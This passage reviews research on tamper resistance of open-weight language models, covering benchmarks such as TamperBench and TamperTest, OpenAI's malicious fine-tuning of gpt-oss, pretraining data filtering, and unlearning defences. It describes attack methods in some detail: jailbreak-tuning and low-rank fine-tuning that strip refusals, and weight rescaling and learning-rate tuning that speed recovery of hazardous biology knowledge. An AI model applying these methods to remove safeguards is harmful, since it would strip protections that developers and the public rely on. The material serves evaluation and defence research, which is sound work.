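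TamperBench varies the model, the attack and the attack's settings, and scores every result in the same way. The main experiment covered 21 open-weight models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each with a published defence such as TAR, RR or LAT. Of the nine attacks, six fine-tuned the model on harmful data, two fine-tuned it on harmless data to imitate an accident, and one altered its internal representations while it was answering.

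The benchmark measures whether a model still refuses harmful requests, so it says little about unlearning. An evaluator called StrongREJECT gives each answer to a harmful request a score from 0 to 1, depending on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. Usefulness is accuracy on 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning. TamperBench reports the result of

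maximize H(c) over all settings c with U(c) ≥ 0.9·U₀

where H(c) is the average StrongREJECT score after an attack with settings c, U(c) is MMLU-Pro accuracy after the attack, and U₀ is the accuracy before it. Suppose a model starts at 40% on MMLU-Pro, so that the limit is 36%. One attack reaches a harmfulness score of 0.95 and leaves accuracy at 20%, and another reaches 0.85 and leaves it at 37%. The result is 0.85, because the first attack ruined the model. In one real case, unconstrained fine-tuning lowered Qwen3-8B from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro. A model in that state may agree to everything and help with very little.

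All 21 models exceeded 0.74 under at least one attack that stayed within the limit. The most effective attack for 14 of them was a type of jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful training examples with jailbreak prompts. It averaged 0.84, compared with 0.81 and 0.82 for ordinary fine-tuning on harmful data. Even fine-tuning on harmless data weakened refusals. Hossain and colleagues ran only a few attacks on larger models, with 30 attempts each, but these models were vulnerable too. After low-rank fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93.

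The published defences did little. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the TAR model's MMLU-Pro accuracy before any attack was about 18%, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Eight points of that gap arose because the TAR model did not follow the answer format, and the rest came from wrong answers.

Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences to each of three base models, producing another 21 defended models. None withstood the full set of attacks while remaining useful. Some of these defences were designed for weaker attackers, so the researchers also tried an attack of at most 64 steps with only 2% harmful training data. After they tuned its settings, a defence called Booster lowered the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength low-rank attack, the harmfulness score was still at least 0.82 for every defence tuned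 this way.

Booster's result fits the kind of limited claim that Qi and colleagues recommend. It could support saying that Qwen3-8B, with this defence, tolerates a small amount of harmful data in a short fine-tuning run. That might interest a company that sells fine-tuning, but it would not justify publishing the weights of a model that relies on the defence.

TamperBench uses a single multiple-choice test, MMLU-Pro, to limit how much usefulness a model can lose. Hossain and colleagues justify this by showing that when MMLU-Pro scores fall by at least 10%, scores on four other tests, of conversation, mathematics, programming and following instructions, also fall by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases. To support the limit, they would also need to show that these other abilities remain intact when MMLU-Pro scores do. This matters because MMLU had missed severe damage in TAR and LLMU models.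 TamperBench could therefore count some broken models as successful attacks, though a broken model would be unlikely to get a high StrongREJECT score, which depends on specific and convincing answers.

### TamperTest: the whole course of an attack

TamperBench reports the state of a model at the end of an attack. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, object that this treats a model that withholds knowledge for 400 steps and then gives way like one that fails at step 50. Their benchmark tests the model every 100 steps during fine-tuning and combines the results in the tamper resistance integral (TRI):

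TRI = (1/T)·∫<sub>0</sub><sup>T</sup> Safety(t)·Capability(t) dt

Here t is the training step and T is the total number of steps, 500 in the paper's experiments. Safety(t) is the share of WMDP biology questions that the model gets wrong, and Capability(t) is its average accuracy on three general tests, MMLU, TruthfulQA and the science questions of ARC. The paper prints the formula without the factor 1/T, but its published scores are below 0.4, which is possible over 500 steps only with division by T. With this factor, the TRI is the average of the product over the attack.

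Dahlgren and Muhamed multiply the measures of safety and capability at each step of the attack because a model should be safe and capable at the same time. Multiplying the two averages instead could give a good score to a model that was capable early in the attack and safe only later, after it had broken down.

Consider three invented models, tested at steps 0, 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500, with straight lines drawn between the results.

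| Model | Safety | Capability | TRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 up to step 400, then 0.3 at step 500 | 0.6 throughout | 0.40 |
| B | 0.7 at step 0, then 0.3 from step 100 | 0.6 throughout | 0.20 |
| C | 0.75 throughout | 0.25 throughout | 0.19 |

For model A, the product is 0.42 until step 400 and 0.18 at the end, so its average over the five intervals is (4 × 0.42 + 0.30) / 5 ≈ 0.40. A and B begin and end with the same results, so only the integral distinguishes them. Model C never reveals anything, but it gets the lowest score because it is guessing on every test.

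Dahlgren and Muhamed compared eleven models of up to 8 billion parameters, using four kinds of training data and fixed settings. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini had the highest TRI, 0.358, followed by Qwen3 1.7B with 0.334. Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 0.321 with the LAT defence, 0.297 with RR and 0.145 with TAR, though the paper's text gives 0.161 for TAR. The undefended model scored 0.316, but it was a later version, Llama 3.1.

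TAR scored low because its capability averaged only 0.144 during the attacks, while its safety averaged 0.917. A safety score of 0.917 means the model got about 8% of the WMDP questions right, well below the 25% expected from guessing. It had probably stopped giving valid answers to many of them. TAR also came last on the unlearning score, the other measure in Che and colleagues' table, again because the model had lost so much of its usefulness.

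LAT's advantage over the undefended model is 0.005, which is too small to mean much. When Dahlgren and Muhamed changed one training setting for Llama 3.1 8B, its score moved by 0.022. Each test used only 100 questions, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points.

The TRI also depends on qualities other than resistance to tampering. A model without safeguards that scored 45% on WMDP biology and 60% on the general tests, both before and after the attack, would have a TRI of 0.55 × 0.60 = 0.33. This would be higher than the TRI of any of the defended models because the model knew little biology. Dahlgren and Muhamed suspect that Phi-3-mini did well because its developers trained it on high-quality synthetic text. Comparing each model's TRI with and without its defence would be more informative about the defences than ranking different models.

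### Measuring the worst case before a release

These benchmarks test whether a safeguard holds. A developer who expects it to fail can instead estimate how dangerous the model would be without it. OpenAI tried to do this for gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, before releasing them in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call their method malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

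OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut its refusal rates to nearly 0% and left its other abilities intact. Then they trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, using OpenAI's methods of reinforcement learning (training by reward), specialist material, and tools such as a web browser. They published only a general description and did not release the models.

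Testing only the released version would have been misleading. It scored 0 on one biology test with written answers because it refused, but after malicious fine-tuning the model exceeded the human experts' score. It remained clearly below the experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even with extra training for that task.

Wallace and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the fine-tuned model was slightly better than o3 on one and worse on the rest. On four external tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it was about as good as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528, an open-weight model with browsing. In cybersecurity it was weaker than o3. They concluded that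 the release might add a small amount to the biological capabilities of open-weight models without advancing the frontier much. This conclusion contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

The comparisons have weaknesses in both directions. Wallace and colleagues did not apply malicious fine-tuning to the rival open-weight models, so they underestimated those models and made gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was. They also compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that did not refuse, as a stand-in for what attackers could get from o3 with jailbreaks. Real users of o3 are monitored and can lose their accounts, unlike users of gpt-oss, so a model weaker than o3 could still give an attacker something new.

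The conclusion also holds only for August 2025 and the capabilities OpenAI measured. Tse and colleagues warn that each release may look acceptable next to the previous ones while the small increases add up. A developer who always compares a new model with the latest open-weight models would not notice the total increase.

Ann-Kathrin Dombrowski and three colleagues released the Safety Gap Toolkit in 2025 to make a simpler version of this measurement widely available. The safety gap is the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. For example, two models might each answer 5% of dangerous requests usefully at release, but without safeguards the smaller might answer 20% and the larger 60%. Their safety gaps would be 15 and 55 points, though ordinary tests would have rated them equally safe.

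Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap widens as models grow, and they want developers to estimate it before training, when choosing a model's size and how much to invest in safety. A small gap may mean that the model lacks the dangerous capability, or that it had no effective safeguards in the first place. Developers should therefore also report how capable the model is without safeguards.

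### What each protocol can establish

The table compares the protocols. Deeb and Roger's RTT answers a separate question, whether unlearned facts are still in the weights.

| Protocol | Attacker's access | Data allowed | Budget | Measure | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Che and colleagues | Prompts, activations and weights | Biology papers, multiple-choice biology questions and ordinary text | At most 16 steps and 128 examples when fine-tuning | WMDP biology accuracy after attack | Eleven types of attack, with short fine-tuning, did not bring the knowledge back |
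| TamperBench | Activations and weights | Harmful and harmless examples | 40 attempts per model and attack | Highest harmfulness with at most 10% loss on MMLU-Pro | Nine tuned attacks did not make a still-useful model comply |
| TamperTest | Weights | Biology text, including a forget set | 500 steps with fixed settings | Average of safety times capability | The model stayed both safe and capable for most of four particular attacks |
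| Wallace and colleagues | Weights and OpenAI's training methods | Specialist biology and cybersecurity material | Millions of dollars of computing | Test scores compared with other models and experts | At that date, releasing the model added little to what attackers already had |

Each of these protocols can refute a claim of robustness with one successful attack within the claimed limits, but none can prove robustness, because an attacker may use data, settings or a method the testers did not try. Tse and colleagues write that simulated tampering gives tighter upper bounds on what people could extract from a model. Going by the results of Che and colleagues, this is roughly true for a closed model, because fine-tuning usually recovers at least as much as prompts do. For an open-weight model, a simulated attack gives only a lower bound, since a more skilled attacker with the same access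 might extract more.

The benchmarks also used small models, with at most 8 billion parameters except in TamperBench's brief experiments with 32 and 70 billion. Most of the models came out in 2024 or 2025. A low score after an attack on such a model may show only that it had little dangerous knowledge to recover. OpenAI's study tested a much larger model, but only one.

### What developers should do before releasing weights

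Casper and colleagues found that most technical reports on leading open-weight models do not mention tampering tests. To their knowledge, gpt-oss was the only such model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. They worry that without common tests, developers can satisfy evaluators with superficial safeguards. They also note that papers on defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful fine-tuning steps or examples, but outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred steps at most.

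Casper and colleagues ask for tests that go beyond fine-tuning. A user can also prune a model, merge it with another, store its weights at lower precision (quantization), or use its answers to train a second model (distillation). Researchers have not yet studied these as deliberate attacks on tamper-resistant models. Nobody knows which attacks a tester must run and which are redundant. Casper and colleagues describe the Safety Gap Toolkit and an earlier version of TamperBench as useful beginnings that do not yet solve these problems. TamperBench's search for settings has since addressed one of them, but its attacks still leave out pruning, merging, quantization and distillation.

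Training steps are also a poor unit for measuring an attacker's budget. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. If so, breaking a safeguard that holds for 5,000 steps may cost an attacker little more than breaking one that holds for 1,000. Collecting the training data could be a larger obstacle, but they think it is unclear how much this would slow attackers down.

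Tse and colleagues present a framework proposed jointly by Concordia AI, an AI safety and governance organization, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. They consider worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning necessary before release and want auditors to have full access to the weights and internal states. They say developers should repeat the relevant tests after any material change to the training data, the model's tools or the form of release. They also say an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of measured capability than a hosted one, because its developer cannot add protections later.

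The framework sorts models into three zones. Developers can publish a green model, whose risk stays acceptable even after someone has removed its safeguards. They should release a yellow model in stages, for example through a hosted service or to approved researchers first, and hold back a red model until they have evaluated it again. The framework gives no formula for the boundaries between zones. It recommends an overall judgment that includes how well society could withstand the harm, so two developers could put the same model in different zones.

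Tse and colleagues describe Z.AI's GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. Approved security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, and Z.AI then widened access through its hosted service. It published the weights only after finishing the safety evaluations. This order gives a developer time to find a dangerous capability while it can still withdraw the model.

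## 2025 and 2026: filtered training data and the limits of removal

Unlearning starts with a model that already has the hazardous knowledge. A developer who controls pretraining can instead leave hazardous text out of the data, so an attacker has less to recover. In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit EleutherAI or the UK AI Security Institute, tested this on models they trained from scratch. Their filtered models come close to the formal ideal of unlearning, a model trained on everything except the forget set.

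### A filter for the training data

The filter had to use little computation per document, because pretraining collections contain hundreds of millions of documents. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model list key terms from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set. A program then searched every training document for those terms and kept those with fewer than two, about 91% of the total. A small classifier, trained on nearly 200,000 documents that included biology texts labelled by experts, could then judge the rest. Running it took less than 1% of the computation needed to train a model.

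Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion were general web text, and the last 50 billion contained more instructive and specialist material. One model trained on the unfiltered data. For the strictly filtered model, they dropped every document that the word list flagged, without using the classifier. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main phase and 9.4% in the last. For a more lightly filtered model, they kept flagged documents in the last phase if the classifier rated them harmless, so only 5.0% were removed there. The filtered models trained on some of the remaining text twice to reach the same number of tokens.

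Outside biology, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one, both on the 53 MMLU subjects that have little to do with the removed text and on three tests of everyday reasoning and reading. Filtering did affect harmless biology, because a rule that drops any document with two flagged terms, such as "pathogen", also removes ordinary medicine and microbiology. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little. They warn that losing so much text could change a model in ways that standard tests miss, though they expect better classifiers to reduce the loss.

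### Resistance to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning

For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues protected the unfiltered model with circuit breaking, which trains low-rank corrections that turn the activations on hazardous text away from their original direction. Che and colleagues had tested this method under the name RR, and it had the highest unlearning score of the eight methods they compared. O'Brien and colleagues also made a version that added latent adversarial training (LAT). They left out TAR because it takes a lot of compute, is delicate, and had been shown in earlier tests to damage models considerably.

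The main attack assumed full access to the weights. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned each model on two passes through the whole WMDP biology forget set, for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They ran the attack four times, twice updating all the weights and twice using low-rank fine-tuning. The WMDP questions were written from papers in that set, so an attacker could hardly find more relevant text.

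The filtered models were the most resistant, and O'Brien and colleagues put their resistance at more than ten times that of the best methods applied after pretraining. Most earlier defences had failed within several hundred fine-tuning steps. Circuit breaking did better than filtering against only one of the other tampering attacks, which disturbed the model's activations, and only on multiple-choice questions. It also did better against an attack that put solved questions in the prompt without changing the model.

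Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles is a better test of whether any knowledge was hidden, because those articles could not have taught the model the answers. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, much as RMU had when Doshi and Cooper Stickland fine-tuned an RMU-treated model on ordinary web pages. The filtered models' scores did not change, apparently because these models lacked the kind of hidden knowledge that was so easily recovered in the 2024 experiments.

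The attack using hazardous papers therefore measured how fast a model learns a subject it has barely seen in training, rather than how fast it relearns one. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. Each run took about 17 hours on two processors, and the 305 million tokens amount to roughly 1/1,800 of what the model saw in pretraining. Anyone able to run 100 steps could also run thousands. Like Casper and colleagues, O'Brien's group thinks that collecting good training data may be the larger obstacle, since WMDP and its accompanying collections cost more than $200,000 to make and a more dangerous collection would be harder to assemble.

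### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

A model that lacks a fact can still use it if it appears in the prompt. To measure this, O'Brien and colleagues had another model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of papers in the forget set. They asked each question without the abstract (closed book) and with it (open book). Both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well on the open-book version.

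A filtered model that had also gone through circuit breaking failed to answer even when given an abstract that contained the answer. The combination was also more resistant than filtering alone to an attack that placed 16 solved questions in the prompt and to one that disturbed the activations. But no model withstood an attacker who fine-tuned it and then supplied the abstract.

This weakness may matter less than it seems. O'Brien and colleagues expect the model to add little, because a person who can find the right documents can usually read them without its help. They also see an advantage for a company that hosts its own model, which could train the model without dangerous biology and connect it to a database of such material only for trusted users.

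Filtering also seems to work for facts but not for behaviour. Two other groups removed toxic and other harmful text from the training data of smaller models. After safety training, those models were sometimes easier to manipulate with certain prompts than models trained on unfiltered data. When O'Brien and colleagues attacked one group's models with fine-tuning, the filtered ones were not consistently more resistant. The researchers suggest that filtering can remove a scientific fact because it is precise and comes from few documents. Insulting someone or agreeing to a harmful request, they suggest, takes no precise knowledge, and a model can learn the tendency from almost anywhere in its training data.

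They also tried a version of Roger's idea of teaching false facts. They had a language model rewrite the forget set with errors, subtle in one version and crude in another, and mixed the result into the last phase of training. The models may have learned the real material slightly more slowly afterwards, but the gain over filtering alone was not convincing. They suspect that the errors, invented separately for each document, did not form a coherent false picture of the subject.

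The conclusions are limited because the models are small, handle only text and were not trained to follow instructions. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training when the unfiltered model passed 50% on the original WMDP biology questions, so there was little knowledge to suppress. A larger model might infer more from the biology left in its training data after filtering, and they call for tests at several sizes. By August 2025, several leading developers, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, had said that they filter pretraining data for harmful content, but none had explained precisely what they removed or how they checked the result.

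### No information, but quick to learn

In October 2026, Rosati and colleagues, a group that overlaps with the RepNoise team, proved that removing information from a model's weights does not put a minimum on the number of steps an attacker needs. The RepNoise paper had tied resistance to low mutual information between harmful text and a model's activations, and Deeb and Roger had defined removal as zero mutual information between a fact and the weights. The proof applies even when hazardous documents never enter training and nothing else in the data depends on them, so that the weights contain no information about them.

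The reason is that two models can behave identically and still respond differently to training. Take a model with two weights, a and b, that answers a·b·x to an input x of +1 or −1, where the correct answer is x itself. The loss is ½(ab − 1)², so the model has mastered the task when ab = 1. With weights (0, 1) it answers 0 to everything, and its answers contain no information about the correct ones. The same is true with weights (0, 0). The gradient is

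((ab − 1)·b, (ab − 1)·a)

which is (−1, 0) for the model at (0, 1). One step with a learning rate of 1 takes it to (1, 1), where every answer is right. At (0, 0) the gradient is (0, 0), so this kind of training never changes the weights. One model recovers in a single step and the other never does, although no test of their answers could tell them apart.

Even when a fact does enter training, the amount of information about it left in the weights doesn't determine how quickly it can be recovered. In another example from the paper, the model is a single number θ, which is also its answer. The fact to be learned is Y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, while every harmless example has the answer 0. The loss is ½(θ − y)². With a learning rate of 0.5, each training step moves θ halfway towards the example's answer.

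Suppose Y is +1, θ starts at 0, and training takes three steps, one on the fact and two on harmless examples. If the fact comes first, θ goes from 0 to 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125. If it comes last, θ stays at 0 for two steps and ends at 0.5. Either way θ is positive, and it would be negative if Y were −1, so the sign of θ holds the full one bit of information about the fact. The attacker then trains on the fact with the same learning rate. Each step halves the distance between θ and Y, which divides the loss by four. The attack succeeds when the loss is 0.01 or less.

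| The fact in training | θ at release | Loss at release | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen first | 0.125 | 0.383 | 0.096 | 0.024 | 0.006 |
| Seen last | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.031 | 0.008 | |
| Left out | 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.031 | 0.008 |

Recovery takes three steps for a fact seen first and two for a fact seen last, although the weight holds the same amount of information in both cases. By the same formula, a model that never saw the fact also needs three steps (last row), so here leaving the fact out protects no better than showing it early and then training on other things.

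Rosati and colleagues looked for the same effect in a small language model with 160 million parameters. They varied when the model trained on a task while keeping the amount of that training fixed. Recovery tended to be faster when the task came later in training, as in the one-number model, though they did not measure the information in the weights.

In another experiment, they built a component for sorting news articles. At release it always output zero, so its output contained no information about the right category. They then varied the strength of the signal feeding it, which did not change that output. The component typically recovered in one training step at full strength, needed about 306 steps at one-fiftieth of that strength, and did not recover within 500 steps at still lower strengths. An attacker could cancel this difference exactly by raising the learning rate. A defence can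 therefore look strong simply because testers tried only one learning rate.

### The filtered model under a different attack

Rosati and colleagues then applied the argument to two of the models O'Brien's group had released, the unfiltered one and the strictly filtered one. They assumed full access to the weights. Before attacking, they rewrote some of the weights without changing the models' answers.

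A language model relates the tokens in a text to each other through attention scores, which it computes by multiplying numbers called queries and keys. Multiplying all the queries by a factor and dividing all the keys by the same factor leaves every score unchanged. For example, a query of 2 and a key of 3 give 6, and so do a query of 4 and a key of 1.5. But a small training step of size η to increase the product q·k raises it by about η·(q² + k²). That is 13η for the first pair and 18.25η for the second, so the second pair learns faster. This rescaling takes one pass through the weights and needs no data.

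The attack was fine-tuning on 1,173 of the WMDP biology questions for 293 steps, with the other 100 held back for testing. Each result averages three runs with different random seeds.

| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions | Steps to reach 60% on training questions (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
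| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

The rewritten filtered model learned the training questions as well as the unfiltered model did. Rewriting the unfiltered model in the opposite direction made it learn them more slowly than the filtered one, even though it had been trained on all the hazardous text. Rosati and colleagues conclude from these results early in the paper that the tamper resistance found in 2025 is "simply artifacts of the parameterization chosen to represent the model", but they later limit this conclusion to these runs and this amount of training.

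The narrower version fits the evidence better. Accuracy on training questions includes memorized answers. On the held-out questions, rewriting reduced the filtered model's deficit from 14.7 points to 6.0. With only 100 questions, each accuracy has a standard error of about 5 points, so it is unclear whether the remaining gap is real. The seeds changed only the order of the training examples, and all the runs used the same 100 test questions, so the reported spread understates the uncertainty.

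The comparison is also lopsided because Rosati and colleagues sped up the filtered model and slowed the unfiltered one. By the paper's reasoning, an attacker will use the fastest version of a model, so a fair test would compare the fastest version of each. If the researchers had sped up both models, the gap might have stayed wide.

Their attack also differs from the one in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained on the questions themselves rather than on scientific papers, for 293 steps rather than 10,000, and tested with the original multiple-choice questions. Always picking the longest option gives 46% on those questions, about what the filtered model scored before rewriting. Training on more than a thousand questions could well have taught the models such shortcuts, and the rewritten model may have learned them faster. A cloze test, in which the model cannot compare the options, would show how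 much biology it had learned.

The re-test weakens the case for filtering as a guarantee. The 10,000-step result describes the models as O'Brien's group released them, and an attacker can change their form with almost no effort. Rosati and colleagues accept that filtering or unlearning may slow an attack. But they argue that a guarantee needs a limit on how much progress an attacker can make per step, whatever form the attacker puts the model in, and that no measure of the information in a model at release provides that limit.

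The same rewriting undid much of the effect of an unlearning method. In a single run, Rosati and colleagues trained a toy model to sort news into four categories and then made it unlearn two of them. Recovery took 280 steps without the rewriting and 25 with it, using the same training examples and the same choice of learning rates. The rewriting had not changed the model's knowledge or its answers.

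### Training that resists small changes

Developers would have to repeat pretraining to apply data filtering to an existing model, so work on unlearning has continued. Shankar and colleagues surveyed work up to mid-2026 and concluded that none of the families of methods they reviewed produces a model equivalent to one that never saw the forget set. Some newer methods are designed instead to slow relearning.

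One of them borrows sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) from ordinary machine learning, where people use it to find solutions that are less sensitive to small changes. Chongyu Fan and colleagues applied it to unlearning in 2025. The method minimizes the worst loss in a small neighbourhood of the weights:

min<sub>θ</sub> max<sub>‖δ‖ ≤ ρ</sub> L(θ + δ)

where L is the unlearning loss, δ is a change to the weights, and ρ limits its size. If the model still fails on the forget set after every small change, an attacker should have to move the weights further to bring the knowledge back. Nothing in the formula covers larger changes, which an attacker is free to make.

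Two other groups have since compared SAM with their own methods. In RTT tests, which retrain a model on some forgotten facts and test it on others, Xiao and colleagues found that SAM sometimes reduced recovery slightly, but inconsistently and often while lowering general ability. In *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied NPO, the gentler variant of gradient ascent, to Zephyr-7B with and without SAM, then fine-tuned both models on hazardous text. After 125 steps, the model with SAM scored 38.5% on WMDP biology and 35.6% on cybersecurity, compared with 36.4% and 31.1% for NPO alone. SAM helped in several of their tests on TOFU's invented authors, but it slightly weakened resistance to relearning on the hazardous-knowledge questions.

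### Unlearning in the minor directions

Xiao and colleagues first examined where in a model's activations unlearning takes effect. They used principal component analysis, which ranks directions by how much the activations vary along them. For each direction, they measured how far unlearning shifted the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and how much of that shift a relearning attack undid. Unlearning mostly shifted the activations along the few dominant directions that account for most of the variation, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that shift. Shifts along the many minor directions were smaller and held up better against relearning.

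A simplified theory, which treats the model as if it responded linearly to small changes in its weights, gives the share of the change that an attacker reverses in direction k as

1 − exp(−c·σ<sub>k</sub>²·T)

where σ<sub>k</sub>² is the variance in that direction, T is the number of relearning steps, and c is a constant. Suppose that c·σ<sub>k</sub>² is 1 for a dominant direction and 0.01 for a minor one (invented values). After three steps the attacker has reversed 95% of the change in the dominant direction and 3% in the minor one, where reaching 95% would take about 300 steps.

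Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), therefore subtracts the dominant directions from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss, so that training acts on the rest. Removing the same number of random or mid-ranked directions instead gave less protection.

MCU has little effect on its own. The table gives multiple-choice accuracy after RTT. The unlearning starts from a loss that pushes the outputs of certain layers away from their original direction. CIR is Sondej and Yang's method of removing common directions from each weight update.

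| Method | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP biology | Dates of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic loss | 55.8% | 58.8% | 51.5% |
| With MCU | 52.0% | 57.5% | 49.5% |
| With CIR | 37.2% | 29.7% | 39.4% |
| With both | 31.6% | 26.4% | 30.9% |

CIR accounts for most of the improvement, and since Xiao and colleagues did not invent it, their results are an outside check on it. MCU lowers accuracy by a further 3 to 9 points. The 3.3-point drop in biology may be less than one question if the test set is as small as it appears to be. The evidence for MCU comes from its developers, who found similar gains on two other model families, Gemma and Qwen. They did not test resistance to jailbreak prompts or to storing the weights at lower precision, which can also bring knowledge back.

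Rosati and colleagues' objection applies to this theory. It predicts how quickly an attacker can reverse a change, but only for a given parameterization of the model and a given step size. An attacker who rescales the weights or trains longer may find the minor directions easier to restore. Xiao and colleagues address the possibility of longer training. They argue that minor directions hold details specific to single examples, so training on other examples gives no consistent signal for restoring them, however long it lasts.

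### Sealing the gradients

Li, Wang and colleagues start from much the same observation as the proofs above, that a model's answers at release do not determine what fine-tuning can teach it. They tested this on a model that had never been trained on 20 of TOFU's invented authors. They applied RMU as a precaution, using some facts about these authors, and then fine-tuned the model on other facts about them. RMU lowered the model's score at release, but fine-tuning raised it from 0.032 to 0.257, on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how much of an answer the model can complete when given its beginning.

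Their defence, gradient-sealed unlearning, uses a property of the small units inside each layer. A unit takes an input u and passes on φ(u), and the learning signal through it is proportional to the slope φ′(u). In the models they studied, φ is a smooth curve that is nearly flat when u is strongly negative. Its slope is 0.5 at u = 0 but only about −0.0004 at u = −10. A unit with a strongly negative input therefore hardly learns. The defence has three steps:

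1. The developer briefly trains a disposable copy of the model on sample text from the forbidden field.
2. The developer finds the units whose inputs rose most during that training.
3. The developer returns to the original model and trains it so that these inputs become strongly negative, while also suppressing forbidden answers and preserving harmless ones.

An attacker with different text from the same field would probably rely on many of the same units. But when Li, Wang and colleagues blocked all learning through the 10% of channels in each layer that had changed most, the model's gain fell by only about 24%, because the model could still learn through the other channels.

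The main tests compared sealing with eight other defences, including RMU, RepNoise and NPO with SAM. Sealing came first or second in 34 of 36 comparisons on TOFU. The ranking leaves out the undefended model, and in some cases sealing did no better than no defence. With Qwen3.5-9B, when attacker and defender used different facts about the authors in TOFU, the sealed model scored 92.9% at the fifth checkpoint of the attack and the undefended one 90.9%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the highest score an attacker reached while keeping the model useful was 86.2% with sealing and 53.7% without. Sealing did lower the score on the smallest Llama model, to 27.9% from 50.1% without it.

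The WMDP results don't show whether sealing resists relearning, because the attack was too weak to break even RMU. After 125 steps of fine-tuning on hazardous text, sealed Zephyr-7B scored 34.1% in biology, compared with 65.4% for the undefended model. RMU scored 34.8% in the same test, and the 0.7-point difference is well within the margin of error on 1,273 questions. Yet attackers in 2024 had returned RMU models to about 60% with ten harmless examples. Li, Wang and colleagues used the same attack settings against every defence, whereas Qi and colleagues had broken RepNoise and TAR by changing such settings.

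On one of the smaller Qwen models, the sealed version leaked less than four rivals did throughout an attack. But it also leaked less at the start, and the gap narrowed, so the developers do not claim that it learned more slowly. Sealing reduced the average slope of the chosen units on forbidden text by about 24%, far less than the near-total block that the idea suggests, and the attack partly reversed this reduction. Harmless fine-tuning still worked, as three sealed models learned economics about as well as undefended ones. The developers ran these tests themselves, and they did only single runs to trace the mechanism.
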